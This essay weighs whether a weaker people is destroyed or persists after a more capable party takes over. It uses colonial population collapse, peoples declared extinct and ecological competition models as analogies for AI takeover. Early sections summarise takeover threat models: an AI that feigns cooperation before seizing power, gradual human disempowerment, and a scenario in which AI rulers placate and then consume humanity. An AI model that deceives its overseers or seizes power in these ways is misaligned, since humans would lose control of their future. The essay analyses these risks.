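# Extinction or Persistence of the Weaker Party When a More Capable One Takes Over

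## What counts as extinction and what counts as persistence

An asymmetric transition is a period in which a much more capable party (the stronger party) gains control over territory, resources or institutions that a less capable one (the weaker party) held. Capability here means the ability to get one's way through technology, organisation, knowledge or force. The institutions that govern afterwards form the successor order. The best-known example is the European colonisation of the Americas and Australia, and others include the Norman conquest of England and the Manchu conquest of China. Biologists study similar cases, such as native species dying out after rats reach an oceanic island. Many island species left no descendants, while some human peoples still exist despite losing their state and most of their members. Scholars disagree about which outcome is typical, partly because they count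 different things.

The question now also interests people who study artificial intelligence, because AI systems might one day be the stronger party. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means a system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. In an AI takeover, AI systems act against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes routes to AI control ranging from a single system that cooperates at first and then suddenly seizes power to a slow process in which humans cede control as machines replace them in economic, political and social functions. Humans could survive either and still be disempowered, meaning they no longer control their own future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes one such loss, in which humans stop setting goals, something they have so far largely done for themselves.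 They might give up that role willingly, and a few "AI successionists" already welcome the idea that digital species will replace humanity. Giving it up willingly would be disempowerment without a takeover in the strict sense, because the AI systems would not have to act against their developers' intentions.

No ASI has ever existed, so there are no earlier encounters with one to count. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay whose author reports writing it with extensive AI help, collects historical analogies for this reason, arguing that warnings are easy to dismiss as fearmongering without them. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* uses conquest to argue more narrowly that an actor with a minuscule fraction of the world's resources, and technology only somewhat better than its rivals', can still take over large regions. *Some random thoughts about historical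 colonization conflicts* considers the weaker side, comparing the Mexica (the Aztecs), the Māori and Aboriginal Australians, and its author is struck by how unclear the best strategy remains even in hindsight. All three treat past transitions as a reference class, a set of past events used to estimate how often a new event of the same kind ends in a given way. Making such an estimate requires first defining what counts as each outcome.

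### The destruction claim and the persistence claim

According to the destruction claim, large gaps in capability typically end in the near-destruction of the weaker party. The best argument for it depends on a lack of restraint much more than on cruelty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI systems that pursue goals on their own, observes that deals hold when both sides gain from them or when neither can be sure of winning a fight. A predator that hunted its prey to extinction would starve, and two nuclear states that can destroy each other have reason to keep the peace. Without mutual need or mutual danger, nothing in the situation restrains the stronger side, which can do enormous harm without meaning to. Humans, for example, are causing a mass extinction of other species that nobody planned. The paper argues that AI is more like an invasive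 species than a predator, because developers build AI systems to do what humans do, and so to occupy the human niche. Turchin, writing about contact with extraterrestrials, adds that in human warfare, atrocity and genocide are much more likely when the two sides are culturally dissimilar.

The wording of this argument often blurs the line between extinction and lesser harms, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concludes that strong imbalances between human groups have "generally turned out badly for the underdog", which covers everything from annihilation to second-class citizenship. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the weaker party "effectively loses all agency", which could happen to a people without anyone dying.

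Other writers also reason from incentives but dispute the argument's conclusion. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants that an ASI is stronger than humanity, greedy for resources and indifferent to human welfare. He finds that the worst outcome still requires three conditions at once: humans cannot punish the ASI, they cannot flee to a rival, and the ASI is too short-sighted to care about what they will produce later. Humans do get poorer in his analysis as he weakens their position, so his result supports human survival but shows little about human power. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* goes further, proposing that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. But this proposal is about agents that are *mutually* powerful, and the destruction claim assumes there is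 no such balance.

An older form of the destruction claim has a poor record. *Risky Shores*, a history of the idea of savagery in the Pacific, describes a "doomed native" thesis that drew its plausibility from the islanders Europeans knew least. The North American equivalent was the "vanishing American". The British Association for American Studies describes it as a stereotype that mistook military weakness for a general unfitness to survive, even though tribes the government had removed to Oklahoma in the 1830s were adjusting successfully there. These failures are a reason to distrust verdicts that observers reach while a transition is still under way, but they do not refute the modern argument, which rests on incentives rather than supposed unfitness.

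The persistence claim is that populations usually survive and, over centuries, reshape the institutions that replaced their own. The anthropologist Edward Spicer described a mechanism for this in a 1971 article, "Persistent Cultural Systems". He proposed the term "a people" for the human beings who, at a given time, share a system of beliefs and sentiments about historical events. When a people lives inside a state, friction with the state often produces intense collective consciousness and solidarity, and members want to carry on the experience stored in their symbols. On this account, the pressure of conquest can help create the peoples who outlast it. Spicer held that their identities are more stable than large political organisations, and that large states often appear to break up into such peoples when they disintegrate. He suggested more tentatively that states draw on the energy of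 persistent peoples while they form and then dissipate it.

Spicer's model case was the Yaqui of northwest Mexico and Arizona. Officer (1995), in *Edward Holland Spicer*, recounts that Spicer went to Europe in 1970 to look at the Basques, Catalans, Irish and Welsh, who he felt had the same endurance. Because he chose these groups for having lasted, he could learn from them how peoples last, but very little about how often they do.

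Historians of the Pacific have debated the same question. Howe (1977), in *The Fate of the 'Savage' in Pacific Historiography*, attacked the "fatal impact" school, which held that European contact ruined island societies, and emphasized islanders' initiative instead. Chappell (1995), in *Active Agents versus Passive Victims*, accepted that this improved on imperial history but objected that the revisionists had begun to play down depopulation and exploitation, as if mentioning them robbed islanders of dignity. He argued that victims need not be passive and that people who act do so within structures. For example, an islander could bargain shrewdly and still lose most of her family to disease.

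### Five measures of outcome

The jurist Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide", divided the destruction of a nation into components. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), he listed political and social institutions, culture, language, national feelings, religion and economic existence, followed by the security, liberty, health, dignity and lives of individuals. In his chapter, as reproduced on the history website PHDN, he uses confiscated property to illustrate the difference between harming individuals and harming a nation. An occupier that seizes people's goods because they have left the country deprives individuals of their rights, while one that seizes goods solely because the owners are Poles, Jews or Czechs also weakens the owners' nation.

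For comparing transitions, five measures do most of the work:

- Individuals alive: how many of the weaker party's members the transition kills. Later births can restore a population's size but do nothing for the people who died.
- Descendants alive: whether anyone now living descends from the weaker party. If nobody does, the outcome is extinction. Biologists also use that word when only the separate species has gone, even if some of its ancestry survives in another.
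- A recognisable group: whether a population still reproduces itself as a people that its members and outsiders can tell apart. If it does, the outcome is persistence. If the separate population has ended but its descendants live on within another, the outcome is absorption.
- Surviving institutions and language: whether courts, councils, religious offices, land rules or everyday speech from before the transition are still in use.
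- A share in decisions: whether members can affect what the successor order does, to themselves and in general. A living people with no such share is disempowered.

The recognisable group is the hardest of these to define, and anthropologists have done the most work on it. Barth (1969), in *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries*, argued against identifying a group by its customs. On his view, someone is a member if he and others class him as one, and the group continues for as long as people maintain the boundary between members and outsiders, even if its customs and organisation change completely. In his example, Pathans of the southern mountains found the conduct of their northern relatives in Swat so reprehensible that they declared them no longer Pathan. After Barth explained the circumstances in the north, the southerners grudgingly agreed that their relatives were Pathans too and that they themselves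 might act the same way there. Castile and Kushner (2017), in *Persistent Peoples*, a collection first published in 1981, similarly argue that enduring peoples have in common a continuous identity "in resistance to absorption", and that race, homeland and language are secondary.

So a group can persist after its old language and institutions have gone. The measures of persistence can even conflict. ICT's *Culture and Indigenous Nationality* explains that indigenous peoples have often declined to participate as citizens of a national government, giving up a share in its decisions, where participating would mean surrendering their identities, territories and communities.

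Poor records can also make a surviving group look extinct. Panich (2013), in *Archaeologies of Persistence*, uses recent archaeology to challenge the long-standing "terminal" narrative that Spanish missions drove the peoples of coastal California to cultural extinction, and treats the upheavals of the colonial period as one part of a longer native history. Panich and Schneider, in *Categorical Denial*, examined the paperwork for nearly 900 archaeological sites in Marin County, north of San Francisco, and found that archaeologists had concentrated on remains from before European contact at the expense of later ones. To a researcher who relied on those files, the people would seem to disappear at contact because later remains were under-recorded. The archaeologist Michael Wilcox, quoted in Discover's *Of Science & Stories*, blames his own profession more broadly for imposing disease and demographic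 collapse as explanations of cultural extinction. The population collapse was real and enormous in much of the Americas, so deaths and the disappearance of a group need separate entries.

### One invented case, scored five ways

Suppose a people of one million meets a stronger neighbour. Within twenty years, 900,000 of them die and their state falls. The survivors keep their language and their local councils. Two hundred years after the conquest, the government that replaced their state gives them the vote.

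| Measure | Twenty years after | Two hundred years after |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals alive | 100,000 of the original million | The 900,000 deaths stand, whatever the population is now |
| Descendants alive | Yes | Yes |
| A recognisable group | Yes | Yes |
| Institutions and language | Language and councils remain; the state has gone | The same |
| A share in decisions | Local matters only | Local matters and a vote in the state |

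The destruction claim and the persistence claim are both true of this people. Nine in ten died, which is near-destruction in the ordinary sense and far more than the one in ten of Roman decimation. But they survived as a people, and the wider franchise changed the institutions that had replaced their own. Two historians could therefore describe the case in opposite terms and both be factually correct.

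The outcome in the right-hand column is less favourable than it looks. To get back to one million in 200 years, the 100,000 survivors would need to grow by about 1.2 per cent every year. If nine million other people live in the same state by then, the survivors' descendants would have the vote but make up only a tenth of the electorate, where they once had a state of their own. At 25 years to a generation, eight generations would also have lived under laws they had no part in making.

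If the death toll is 100 per cent instead of 90, every other entry in the table falls to zero permanently. This is the only case in which the two claims cannot both be true of the same people. A people can also end by absorption while its members and their descendants do well by every measure. This would happen if nobody were killed and everyone received the vote at once, but after four generations of intermarriage no one spoke the language or called himself a member.

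### Capability has more than one dimension

Historical cases rarely fit the single scale that "stronger" suggests. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook account, describes several hundred conquistadors facing empires with large armies and millions of inhabitants. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* has similar examples: a few thousand Norman and allied troops at Hastings, and a small and relatively poor Portugal that used ships and cannon to force terms on much larger states. The Manchus entered Beijing with the help of a general from the Ming dynasty, which they went on to replace, and then spent decades binding local elites to their rule. Each conqueror had an advantage in some kind of force or coordination, while the conquered had more people and often more wealth or stronger administrative institutions.

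The weaker party's survival depends partly on whether the stronger one needs its labour. A conqueror short of people will probably rely on the conquered to grow food and collect taxes, while one that brings its own farmers mainly wants the land. The weaker party's organisation also matters. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* attributes the Māori's somewhat better terms, compared with those of Aboriginal Australians, partly to their rapid adoption of firearms, their fortifications, and leaders the British could negotiate with.

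An AI system might begin with a mix of strengths and weaknesses like the conquistadors', but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a reason to think the weaknesses would not last. An AI can copy itself as far as its computing resources allow, and it would stop needing human labour once robotics was good enough.

If a historian calls a party "stronger" only because it won, the claim that stronger parties destroy weaker ones becomes partly true by definition, and the count leaves out cases in which a better-armed side failed or withdrew. A fair test has to rate capability on evidence from before the outcome.

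### The date of scoring

The invented people seemed close to extinction at year 20, were a minority without the vote at year 100, and were citizens at year 200. Whether a reader accepts the destruction claim or the persistence claim therefore depends on which year they look at. The writers who announced the "vanishing American" in effect judged too early.

Scoring late also causes problems. After several centuries, a people's position has many causes besides the original conquest, so it is harder to credit or blame the conquest. The people have also had more time to recover or be absorbed. Those who died in the first decades are easier to overlook because they have no descendants to object. The best approach is probably to fix several dates in advance, such as one generation, one century and three centuries after the conquest, and apply them to every case.

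With AI the order could be reversed, with survival first and destruction later. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a scenario in which two artificial general intelligences, systems about as capable as humans at any task, announce themselves as the new government. Fewer than half of all humans accept them, a world war follows, and the side with AI help wins. The survivors then lead pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with the AI systems whose job is to placate them. Someone who scored the outcome in those years would record heavy losses, a surviving species and no human share in decisions. Later the economy stops needing human workers, and the AI rulers begin to harvest the biosphere, humans included, for materials and fuel. The scenario is a story with no probability attached, but it shows that a finding of persistence is provisional,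 unlike a correct finding of extinction, because a people alive at the date of scoring may die out later.

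## Population collapse after contact and the peoples said to have died out

Writers who argue that the more capable party destroys the weaker one usually start with the Americas, where the figure they quote most often is that nine in ten people died within about a century of 1492. Current research roughly supports this figure, but it comes from dividing one uncertain number by another, and it averages over hundreds of peoples whose fates differed widely. Some of those peoples now number in the millions. History books recorded several smaller peoples, in the Americas and on islands elsewhere, as extinct.

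### The population before 1492

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many people lived in the Americas before European contact. The team needed this figure to work out whether enough abandoned farmland had returned to forest to lower the carbon dioxide in the air. They collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and added up every possible combination of one estimate per region. This gave about 2 × 10²⁸ possible totals, with a central value of 60.5 million people and an interquartile range (the middle half of the totals) of 44.8 to 78.2 million. A second method, based on random sampling, gave 64.1 million.

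There is much less evidence for the number of survivors. Only seven regional figures exist for 1600 to 1650, and none is for Amazonia. Koch and colleagues therefore used the median of five published totals for the whole hemisphere, which is about six million people in 1600. A fall from 60.5 million to six million is a loss of 90 per cent.

Koch and colleagues give a range of 87 to 92 per cent for the loss, which is narrower than the evidence allows because they hold the survivors at six million and vary only the starting population. Published totals for 1600 to 1700 run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, and with 14.4 million survivors the loss would be 76 per cent. They also included every earlier study without judging its quality, so their interquartile range measures how much scholars disagree, which may not match how far the estimates are from the truth. The 54.5 million deaths they report are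 the difference between two populations. That figure leaves out someone born in 1530 who died of measles in 1560, but includes children who were never conceived because their would-be parents had died.

Historians have long disputed how many people lived in the Americas before contact, and Noble David Cook (2002) describes the exchanges as frequently acrimonious. They work backwards from army sizes, baptisms, ruined houses and tribute lists, and turning any of these into a population requires a guess, such as how many people lived in a house or how many paid no tribute. Alfred Kroeber arrived at 8.4 million in 1939, and Ángel Rosenblat at 13.4 million in 1954. In 1966 Henry Dobyns proposed 90 to 112.5 million, based on how badly later epidemics hit peoples without immunity. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, calls the low estimates untenable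 and says few researchers would accept the highest. She expects more support for William Denevan's 53.9 million, which draws on detailed regional studies. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) still puts the uncertainty at a factor of 20.

| Estimate | People before 1492 | Loss if six million remained |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 29% |
| Rosenblat | 13.4 million | 55% |
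| Denevan | 53.9 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns, upper figure | 112.5 million | 95% |

If the population at contact was above about 40 million, the choice of estimate hardly changes the percentage lost, though it changes the number of lives lost by tens of millions. The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci is among the more cautious of those who still accept a catastrophe. In *La catastrofe non era un destino* (2005), he suggests a population of perhaps 30 or 40 million at contact and fewer than ten million by the early 1600s, a loss of at least two thirds to three quarters.

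### How the causes compounded

A virgin-soil epidemic is an outbreak among people with no earlier exposure to the disease. Everyone is susceptible at once, parents as well as children. Smallpox kills 30 to 50 per cent of the people who catch it in these conditions, some of them because nobody is well enough to fetch food and water. When measles reached the Yanomama of the Amazon in the twentieth century, researchers watched village life collapse, with few people left to care for the sick.

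Hunger followed because people were too ill to plant or harvest. In Newson's account, few people probably starved outright. Hunger did more harm by making measles and lung and gut infections deadlier, although smallpox seems to kill well-fed and badly fed people alike. European livestock worsened the hunger by trampling unfenced crops.

Colonists then took labour and food from the people who were left. Under the *encomienda*, the Spanish Crown gave individual colonists the right to demand tribute and work from a particular group of Indians. *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (Livi Bacci, 2003) gives a deliberately simple model of the effect on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. In the model, 150,000 Taíno, the island's native people, grow just enough to feed themselves, about 3,000 Spaniards each eat as much as three islanders, and 12,000 men dig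 for gold and grow no food.

In this model, the island produces 138,000 rations but needs 159,000. The shortfall of 21,000 falls on the 117,000 people who are neither mining nor growing food for the miners and the Spaniards, and it cuts what they eat by 18 per cent. Livi Bacci's own formula gives 36 per cent, because it subtracts from these people's food both what the Spaniards and miners eat and the rations of the farmers who grew it. Even 18 per cent is a severe cut for people who store almost no food. If there had been 1.5 million Taíno, as some historians think, the same demands would have reduced their food by less than 2 per cent. The size of the population before contact therefore affects the explanation of its fall, since forced labour looks deadly if the starting figure is low, while disease seems to be the only explanation left if it is high.

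People fled these demands, which made things worse. Taíno who escaped to the mountains of Hispaniola abandoned their fields. In the Andes, the *mita*, a labour draft, sent about 13,500 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí, some of them from hundreds of miles away. Mining accidents killed several hundred people a year, but Newson thinks the draft reduced the population mainly because people left home to escape it, which broke up families. She compares it with Ecuador's textile workshops, where the work was very harsh but the workers stayed in their own communities. Those communities survived better than ones whose members did lighter work far away.

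Fewer children were born after contact. Epidemics killed women of childbearing age and left widows and widowers who needed years to find new partners. On Hispaniola, miners spent up to ten months a year away from their wives. Spaniards also took native women as concubines, which left two of the island's towns with only eight native women for every ten native men. By 1514, children under 14 made up only 10 per cent of the Taíno. In Huánuco in Peru, the average family shrank, by one estimate, from about six people before contact to 2.5 in 1560.

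Population loss also changed how disease spread. Measles needs a population of perhaps 200,000 to 500,000 to keep circulating. In a population that large, most adults are immune because they caught it as children. In a small community it dies out, a generation grows up without exposure, and the next traveller who brings it infects adults and children together. A people that had fallen below the threshold therefore kept having epidemics much like the first for as long as outsiders kept arriving.

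### Disease or colonial rule

Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths mainly to epidemics. Their best argument is that many diseases struck the Americas in succession, whereas the Black Death in Europe was a single disease. If eight diseases arrive in turn and each kills 30 per cent of those still alive, about 6 per cent of the population remains. Disease also travelled ahead of conquest, and smallpox probably reached the Andes before Pizarro's soldiers did. The Royal Society of Canada's *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion* also considers outbreaks the most plausible cause of Mexico's collapse. Few historians think the conquistadors could have killed so many people directly, and Newson judges that the conquest itself caused relatively few deaths.

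Livi Bacci replies that epidemics are self-limiting when the same disease returns. He imagines 1,000 people who all catch smallpox, with half dying. The disease returns every ten years but can infect only children born since the last outbreak. After six epidemics 202 people are left, or 415 if smallpox kills 30 per cent of those infected. Both figures would be higher if the calculation allowed for population growth between outbreaks. A more detailed simulation he cites, with two epidemics ten years apart and an average fatality of 40 per cent, has the population at 62 per cent of its original size after twenty years, or 77 per cent if it would otherwise have grown by 1 per cent a year.

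Colonial conditions matter most in explaining why populations failed to recover from the deaths. Differences between regions also suggest that these conditions mattered. By 1571 the population of the central Andean highlands had fallen to a bit under a third of its earlier size, while on the adjacent coast only one person remained for every 58 before. The contrast between highlands and lowlands was similar but smaller in Ecuador and central Mexico. Newson argues that malaria, which thrives in the lowlands, is not the likely cause, because it spread with the traffic in African slaves, whom colonists often brought in after the native labour force had already collapsed.

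*The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi-Bacci, 2006) adds cases that disease alone cannot explain. The Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite recurrent epidemics. In Peru, civil wars were the major cause of population decline in the first two decades of Spanish rule.

In the edited volume *Beyond Germs*, Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund (2015) make a similar case for North America, with genocide, forced labour and displacement among the causes. Kelton argues that colonial violence and war did more to depopulate the Cherokee than smallpox did. Another contributor, David Jones, objects to the virgin-soil story partly because it is morally neutral, blaming germs and holding nobody responsible. In her review, *Devastation beyond germs*, Decker (2017) finds the volume convincing on its main point but somewhat insular, and wishes it had included demographers and experts on infectious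 disease. The book also deals mostly with regions of the present United States, where colonists took land on a large scale, so its findings may not apply to highland Mexico. Slavery, at least, was widespread. W. W. Norton's textbook *The Americas Join the Global Web* cites estimates that between two and four million native Americans were enslaved from 1500 to 1800.

The older idea that native Americans were genetically more vulnerable to disease has lost support. Newson thought in 1993 that low genetic diversity might explain part of the mortality, but Koch and colleagues found no evidence of a causal link. Disease probably caused most of the deaths on the mainland, though perhaps not on Hispaniola. Labour drafts, displacement and lost births explain much of why the mainland population kept falling.

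### The arithmetic of decline and recovery

A population that falls steadily by 90 per cent in a century loses about 2.3 per cent each year. Someone living through it might not notice anything in most years. After two such centuries, 1 per cent of the original number remains. A population of 60 million would still have 600,000 people, enough for many towns and several languages. A people of 1,000 would have ten. Perhaps two or three of them would be women young enough to have children, and some of the men might be their brothers and so unsuitable as partners.

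A population that has lost 90 per cent must grow tenfold to recover, which takes about 230 years even at a steady 1 per cent a year. The native population of central Mexico reached its low point in the 1620s. In the second half of that century, the recorded population of the bishoprics of Mexico, Puebla and Michoacán grew by about 20 per cent, or under 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate, a tenfold recovery would take more than 600 years. Recovery may have begun in Ecuador as early as the 1590s, though historians suspect that officials had just become better at registering taxpayers. In Peru, recovery did not begin until after 1750.

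Indigenous populations have grown much faster in the last century. The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean put the Indigenous population of Latin America at about 58 million in 2018. In the 2020 United States census, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, 3.7 million of them with no other race. Canada's 2021 census counted 1.8 million Indigenous people. These figures add up to about 70 million, more than Koch and colleagues' estimate for 1492.

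The comparison makes the present look better than it is, though, because modern censuses let people identify themselves, and many who identify as native also have European or African ancestors. Native people made up nearly all of the hemisphere's population in 1492 and make up about 7 per cent of it now.

### Four peoples declared extinct

Large populations could lose nine tenths of their members and still survive as peoples. Smaller ones were in much greater danger, and observers declared several of them extinct. The numbers below are mostly rough, and the last column depends heavily on who is considered a member.

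| People | Before the collapse | Lowest estimate or count | Supposed end | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno of Hispaniola | 200,000 to 300,000 (1492) | Under 500 (1548) | Mid-1500s | Many people of part-Taíno descent |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Perhaps 3,000 to 8,000 (1803) | 47 in the government settlement (1847), plus families elsewhere | 1876 | About 30,000 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents (2021 census) |
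| Moriori | About 1,700 (1835) | About 100 (1862) | 1933 | 738 (2013 census) |
| Beothuk | Perhaps 500 to 2,000 | About a dozen (1823) | 1829 | No community; descent disputed |

Estimates for the Taíno of Hispaniola in 1492 range from 60,000 to eight million. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported four million. If he was right, the population had fallen by 98.5 per cent by 1508, when 60,000 were recorded (Koch and colleagues print 85 per cent, apparently by mistake). Livi Bacci bases his much lower figure on several independent checks, including how much food the island could grow and how much gold it paid in tribute. He also uses a Spanish list of 362 chiefs from 1514. Chiefs inherited their office and each headed a village of a few hundred people, so there were probably about as many villages twenty years earlier. Only 26,000 Taíno remained by 1514. If there were 250,000 in 1492, the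 population fell by nearly 10 per cent a year, more than four times the average rate for the hemisphere.

Livi Bacci finds no record of a deadly epidemic on Hispaniola before the smallpox of 1518–19, although the Spaniards there wrote a good deal. Koch and colleagues date a first outbreak to 1497, and disease may well have killed people without anyone describing an epidemic. But witnesses who argued at the time about the causes of the decline mostly blamed the gold mines and the *encomienda*. The 1514 distribution split the Taíno among 498 Spanish masters and divided many communities between several of them.

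The chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo more or less declared the natives extinct, writing that in 1548 fewer than 500 of the original stock were thought to remain. Modern historians have often followed him. Livi Bacci also says that the communities had died out by mid-century, but he notes that some islanders survived by mixing with Spaniards, Africans and Indians from elsewhere.

Ancient DNA has confirmed that the Taíno left descendants. *Origins and genetic legacies of the Caribbean Taino* (Schroeder et al., 2018) reports the genome of a woman who lived in the Bahamas about a thousand years ago, and finds that the native American part of modern Puerto Ricans' ancestry is closely related to hers. *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes et al., 2021) estimates the share of ancestry from the islands' earlier inhabitants at roughly 14 per cent in Puerto Rico, 6 per cent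 in the Dominican Republic and 4 per cent in Cuba. Its genetic estimate of the population at contact is only some tens of thousands for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together, which is hard to reconcile with 60,000 people on Hispaniola alone in 1508.

These results show absorption rather than extinction. Some Caribbean people now call themselves Taíno and have organised under that name. DNA cannot settle whether they are a continuation of the earlier Taíno or a new people descended from them, because that is a question about identity.

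Tasmania had been an island for some 10,000 years when British soldiers and convicts landed in 1803. Sheep farming spread in the 1820s, and the war that followed killed more than 200 colonists and at least several hundred Aboriginal people. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial government, persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. About 200 went to a settlement on Flinders Island, where respiratory disease killed most of them and very few children survived to adulthood. The last 47 moved to Oyster Cove, near Hobart, in 1847. When a woman named Truganini died in 1876, colonists and scientists treated her as the last of her race.

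The claim that the Aboriginal Tasmanians had died out was wrong even on the evidence of the time. Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island to Aboriginal parents, had eleven children, and in 1884 the Tasmanian parliament granted her land in recognition of her ancestry. Other families lived on the islands of Bass Strait, descended from Aboriginal women and the seal hunters who had taken them there, many by force. Parliament created a reserve for these islanders in 1912, when extinction was still the official view.

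The two beliefs were compatible only because officials left people of mixed descent out of the count. Under that rule, a people shrinks whenever its members marry out, even if all their children grow up in the community. The evidence of continuity in Tasmania comes mainly from genealogy, with little from ancient DNA. The modern census figure overstates natural growth because some of those counted have mainland Aboriginal ancestors and because more people now choose to identify as Aboriginal. Most of the losses are still real. No original Tasmanian language survives in full, and the one the community now teaches was reconstructed from word lists.

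The Moriori are a Polynesian people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Their law, which they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku, forbade killing. Sealers and whalers brought disease after 1791. In 1835 some 900 Māori from two tribes, armed with muskets, arrived on a European ship and took the islands. The Moriori met, debated whether to fight, and kept to Nunuku's law. The invaders killed around 300 of them, enslaved the rest, and forbade them to marry one another. Moriori elders later compiled a register of everyone alive in 1835, so the collapse is better documented than most. By 1862 about 100 Moriori were left, 94 per cent fewer than in 1835. In 1870 a court awarded over 97 per cent of the islands' land to the Māori.

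When Tommy Solomon died in 1933, newspapers called him the last full-blooded Moriori and reported the end of his people. But Solomon and other Moriori had children. New Zealand schools nevertheless taught for decades that the Moriori were an earlier race whom the Māori had wiped out. Descendants have since revived the community, and in 2021 parliament passed a law settling their historical claims. Here too, the proof of descent comes more from family records than from genetics.

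The Beothuk of Newfoundland moved between the coast, where they caught salmon, seals and seabirds, and the interior, where they hunted caribou. European fishing crews, and later settlers, gradually occupied the best parts of the coast. The Beothuk mostly avoided them. They could pick up iron from fishing stations left empty over the winter, so they had little reason to trade, and they never had guns, missionaries or official protectors. Pushed inland, they went hungry. Trappers killed some in raids, and others died of tuberculosis. In 1823 trappers took a starving young woman named Shanawdithit, who described a people reduced to little more than a dozen. When she died of tuberculosis in St John's in 1829, her contemporaries considered the Beothuk extinct.

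The genetic evidence for living Beothuk descendants is suggestive at most. Duggan and colleagues (2017) compared mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, from Beothuk remains and from a much older people of Newfoundland, and found no close relationship. Carr (2020) then found lineages closely related to Beothuk ones in living people. But a shared maternal lineage may go back to an ancestor who lived before the Beothuk were a separate people, so a match does not show descent from anyone in Shanawdithit's generation. The Mi'kmaq of Newfoundland and the nearby mainland have traditions of Beothuk relatives, which are plausible because a few Beothuk families could have joined them without being recorded.

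### Why the Beothuk came closest

By most measures, the Beothuk come closest to real extinction. No community survives, nobody speaks the language, and no living person has an undisputed line of descent from them. If the Mi'kmaq traditions are right, though, the Beothuk too were absorbed into another people rather than dying out.

Small peoples were vulnerable from the start. Losses that would be minor in Mexico can wipe out a people of 1,000, and the survivors may struggle to find marriage partners. A group of a dozen people, several of them close relatives, may have no permissible marriages left at all. Newson describes two related peoples of Brazil, the Tapirapé and the Tenetehara. The Tapirapé kept strict marriage rules and limits on family size after epidemics had reduced their numbers, and they continued to decline, while the Tenetehara, who had looser rules, survived.

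Living on an island adds to the danger because people have nowhere to go. Mainland peoples could retreat beyond colonial control or merge with neighbours who spoke a related language, and the Guaraní went to Jesuit missions for protection from Portuguese slave raiders. The Moriori had no neighbours within reach, and Aboriginal Tasmanians could leave Tasmania only in British boats. The Beothuk could retreat to the interior of their island, but it could not feed them all year.

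Size and isolation cannot be the whole explanation, however. The Taíno were a hundred times as numerous as the Beothuk and still ceased to exist as a separate population within about sixty years. They have far more descendants than the Beothuk because the Spaniards lived among them and had children with them, often by coercion. The Tasmanian families of Bass Strait have a similar origin. The Beothuk's distance from the newcomers probably spared them some of that abuse, but it also kept them from leaving descendants in the main way the others did.

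These four cases are a poor sample of peoples who faced extinction. They are famous partly because someone was there to dispute the claim that the people had died out, or at least to write down a name for the last survivor. Newson reports that the Tupinambá of the Brazilian coast fell from 103,000 to 7,000 by 1600, and many smaller groups in the Caribbean and the tropical lowlands disappeared without anyone recording it. Some of these groups, nobody knows how many, probably left no descendants.

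## What happens to other species when a more capable one arrives

The Beothuk lost much of their food when newcomers occupied the coast, regardless of what the newcomers intended. Ecologists call this competition, where two populations draw on the same limited resource and each leaves less for the other. Under the competitive exclusion principle, two species that need the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. Even a slight advantage lets one replace the other, unless the weaker species shifts to a different way of living. The principle is usually named after Georgy Gause, a Russian biologist who studied competing microorganisms in the 1930s.

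### The competition equations

The standard model of competition is a pair of equations named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. With the weaker species as number 1 and the stronger as number 2, they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species alive at a given time, t.
- dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change.
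- r₁ and r₂ are the fastest rates at which each species can grow, which it approaches when the habitat is almost empty.
- K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of each species that the habitat would support if the other were absent.
- α₁₂ is how much one member of the stronger species costs the weaker. If it is 0.5, two of the stronger species use up as much of what the weaker needs as one extra member of the weaker species would.
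- α₂₁ is the cost in the other direction.

The expression in brackets is the room left for a species to grow. Of the weaker species' K₁ places, its own members occupy N₁ and the stronger species takes up another α₁₂N₂. The weaker species' population grows while places remain and shrinks when N₁ + α₁₂N₂ exceeds K₁.

To find out whether the weaker species can persist, suppose it has become very rare. The stronger species has by then filled the habitat to K₂, so the room left for the weaker one is K₁ − α₁₂K₂. If K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂, the few survivors multiply again. If it is smaller, they dwindle to nothing. (The exception is when each species harms the other more than it harms itself. Whichever has the head start then wins, but this cannot happen with the numbers below.)

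In the Lotka–Volterra model of competition, each species has a carrying capacity, which is the population it can sustain alone. In this example, it is K₁ = 100 for the weaker species and K₂ = 200 for the stronger one. Each member of the weaker species takes up as much of the stronger species' capacity as α₂₁ = 0.3 of a stronger individual would, and α₁₂ measures the reverse effect. When both species survive, the weaker one settles at a population of (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁).

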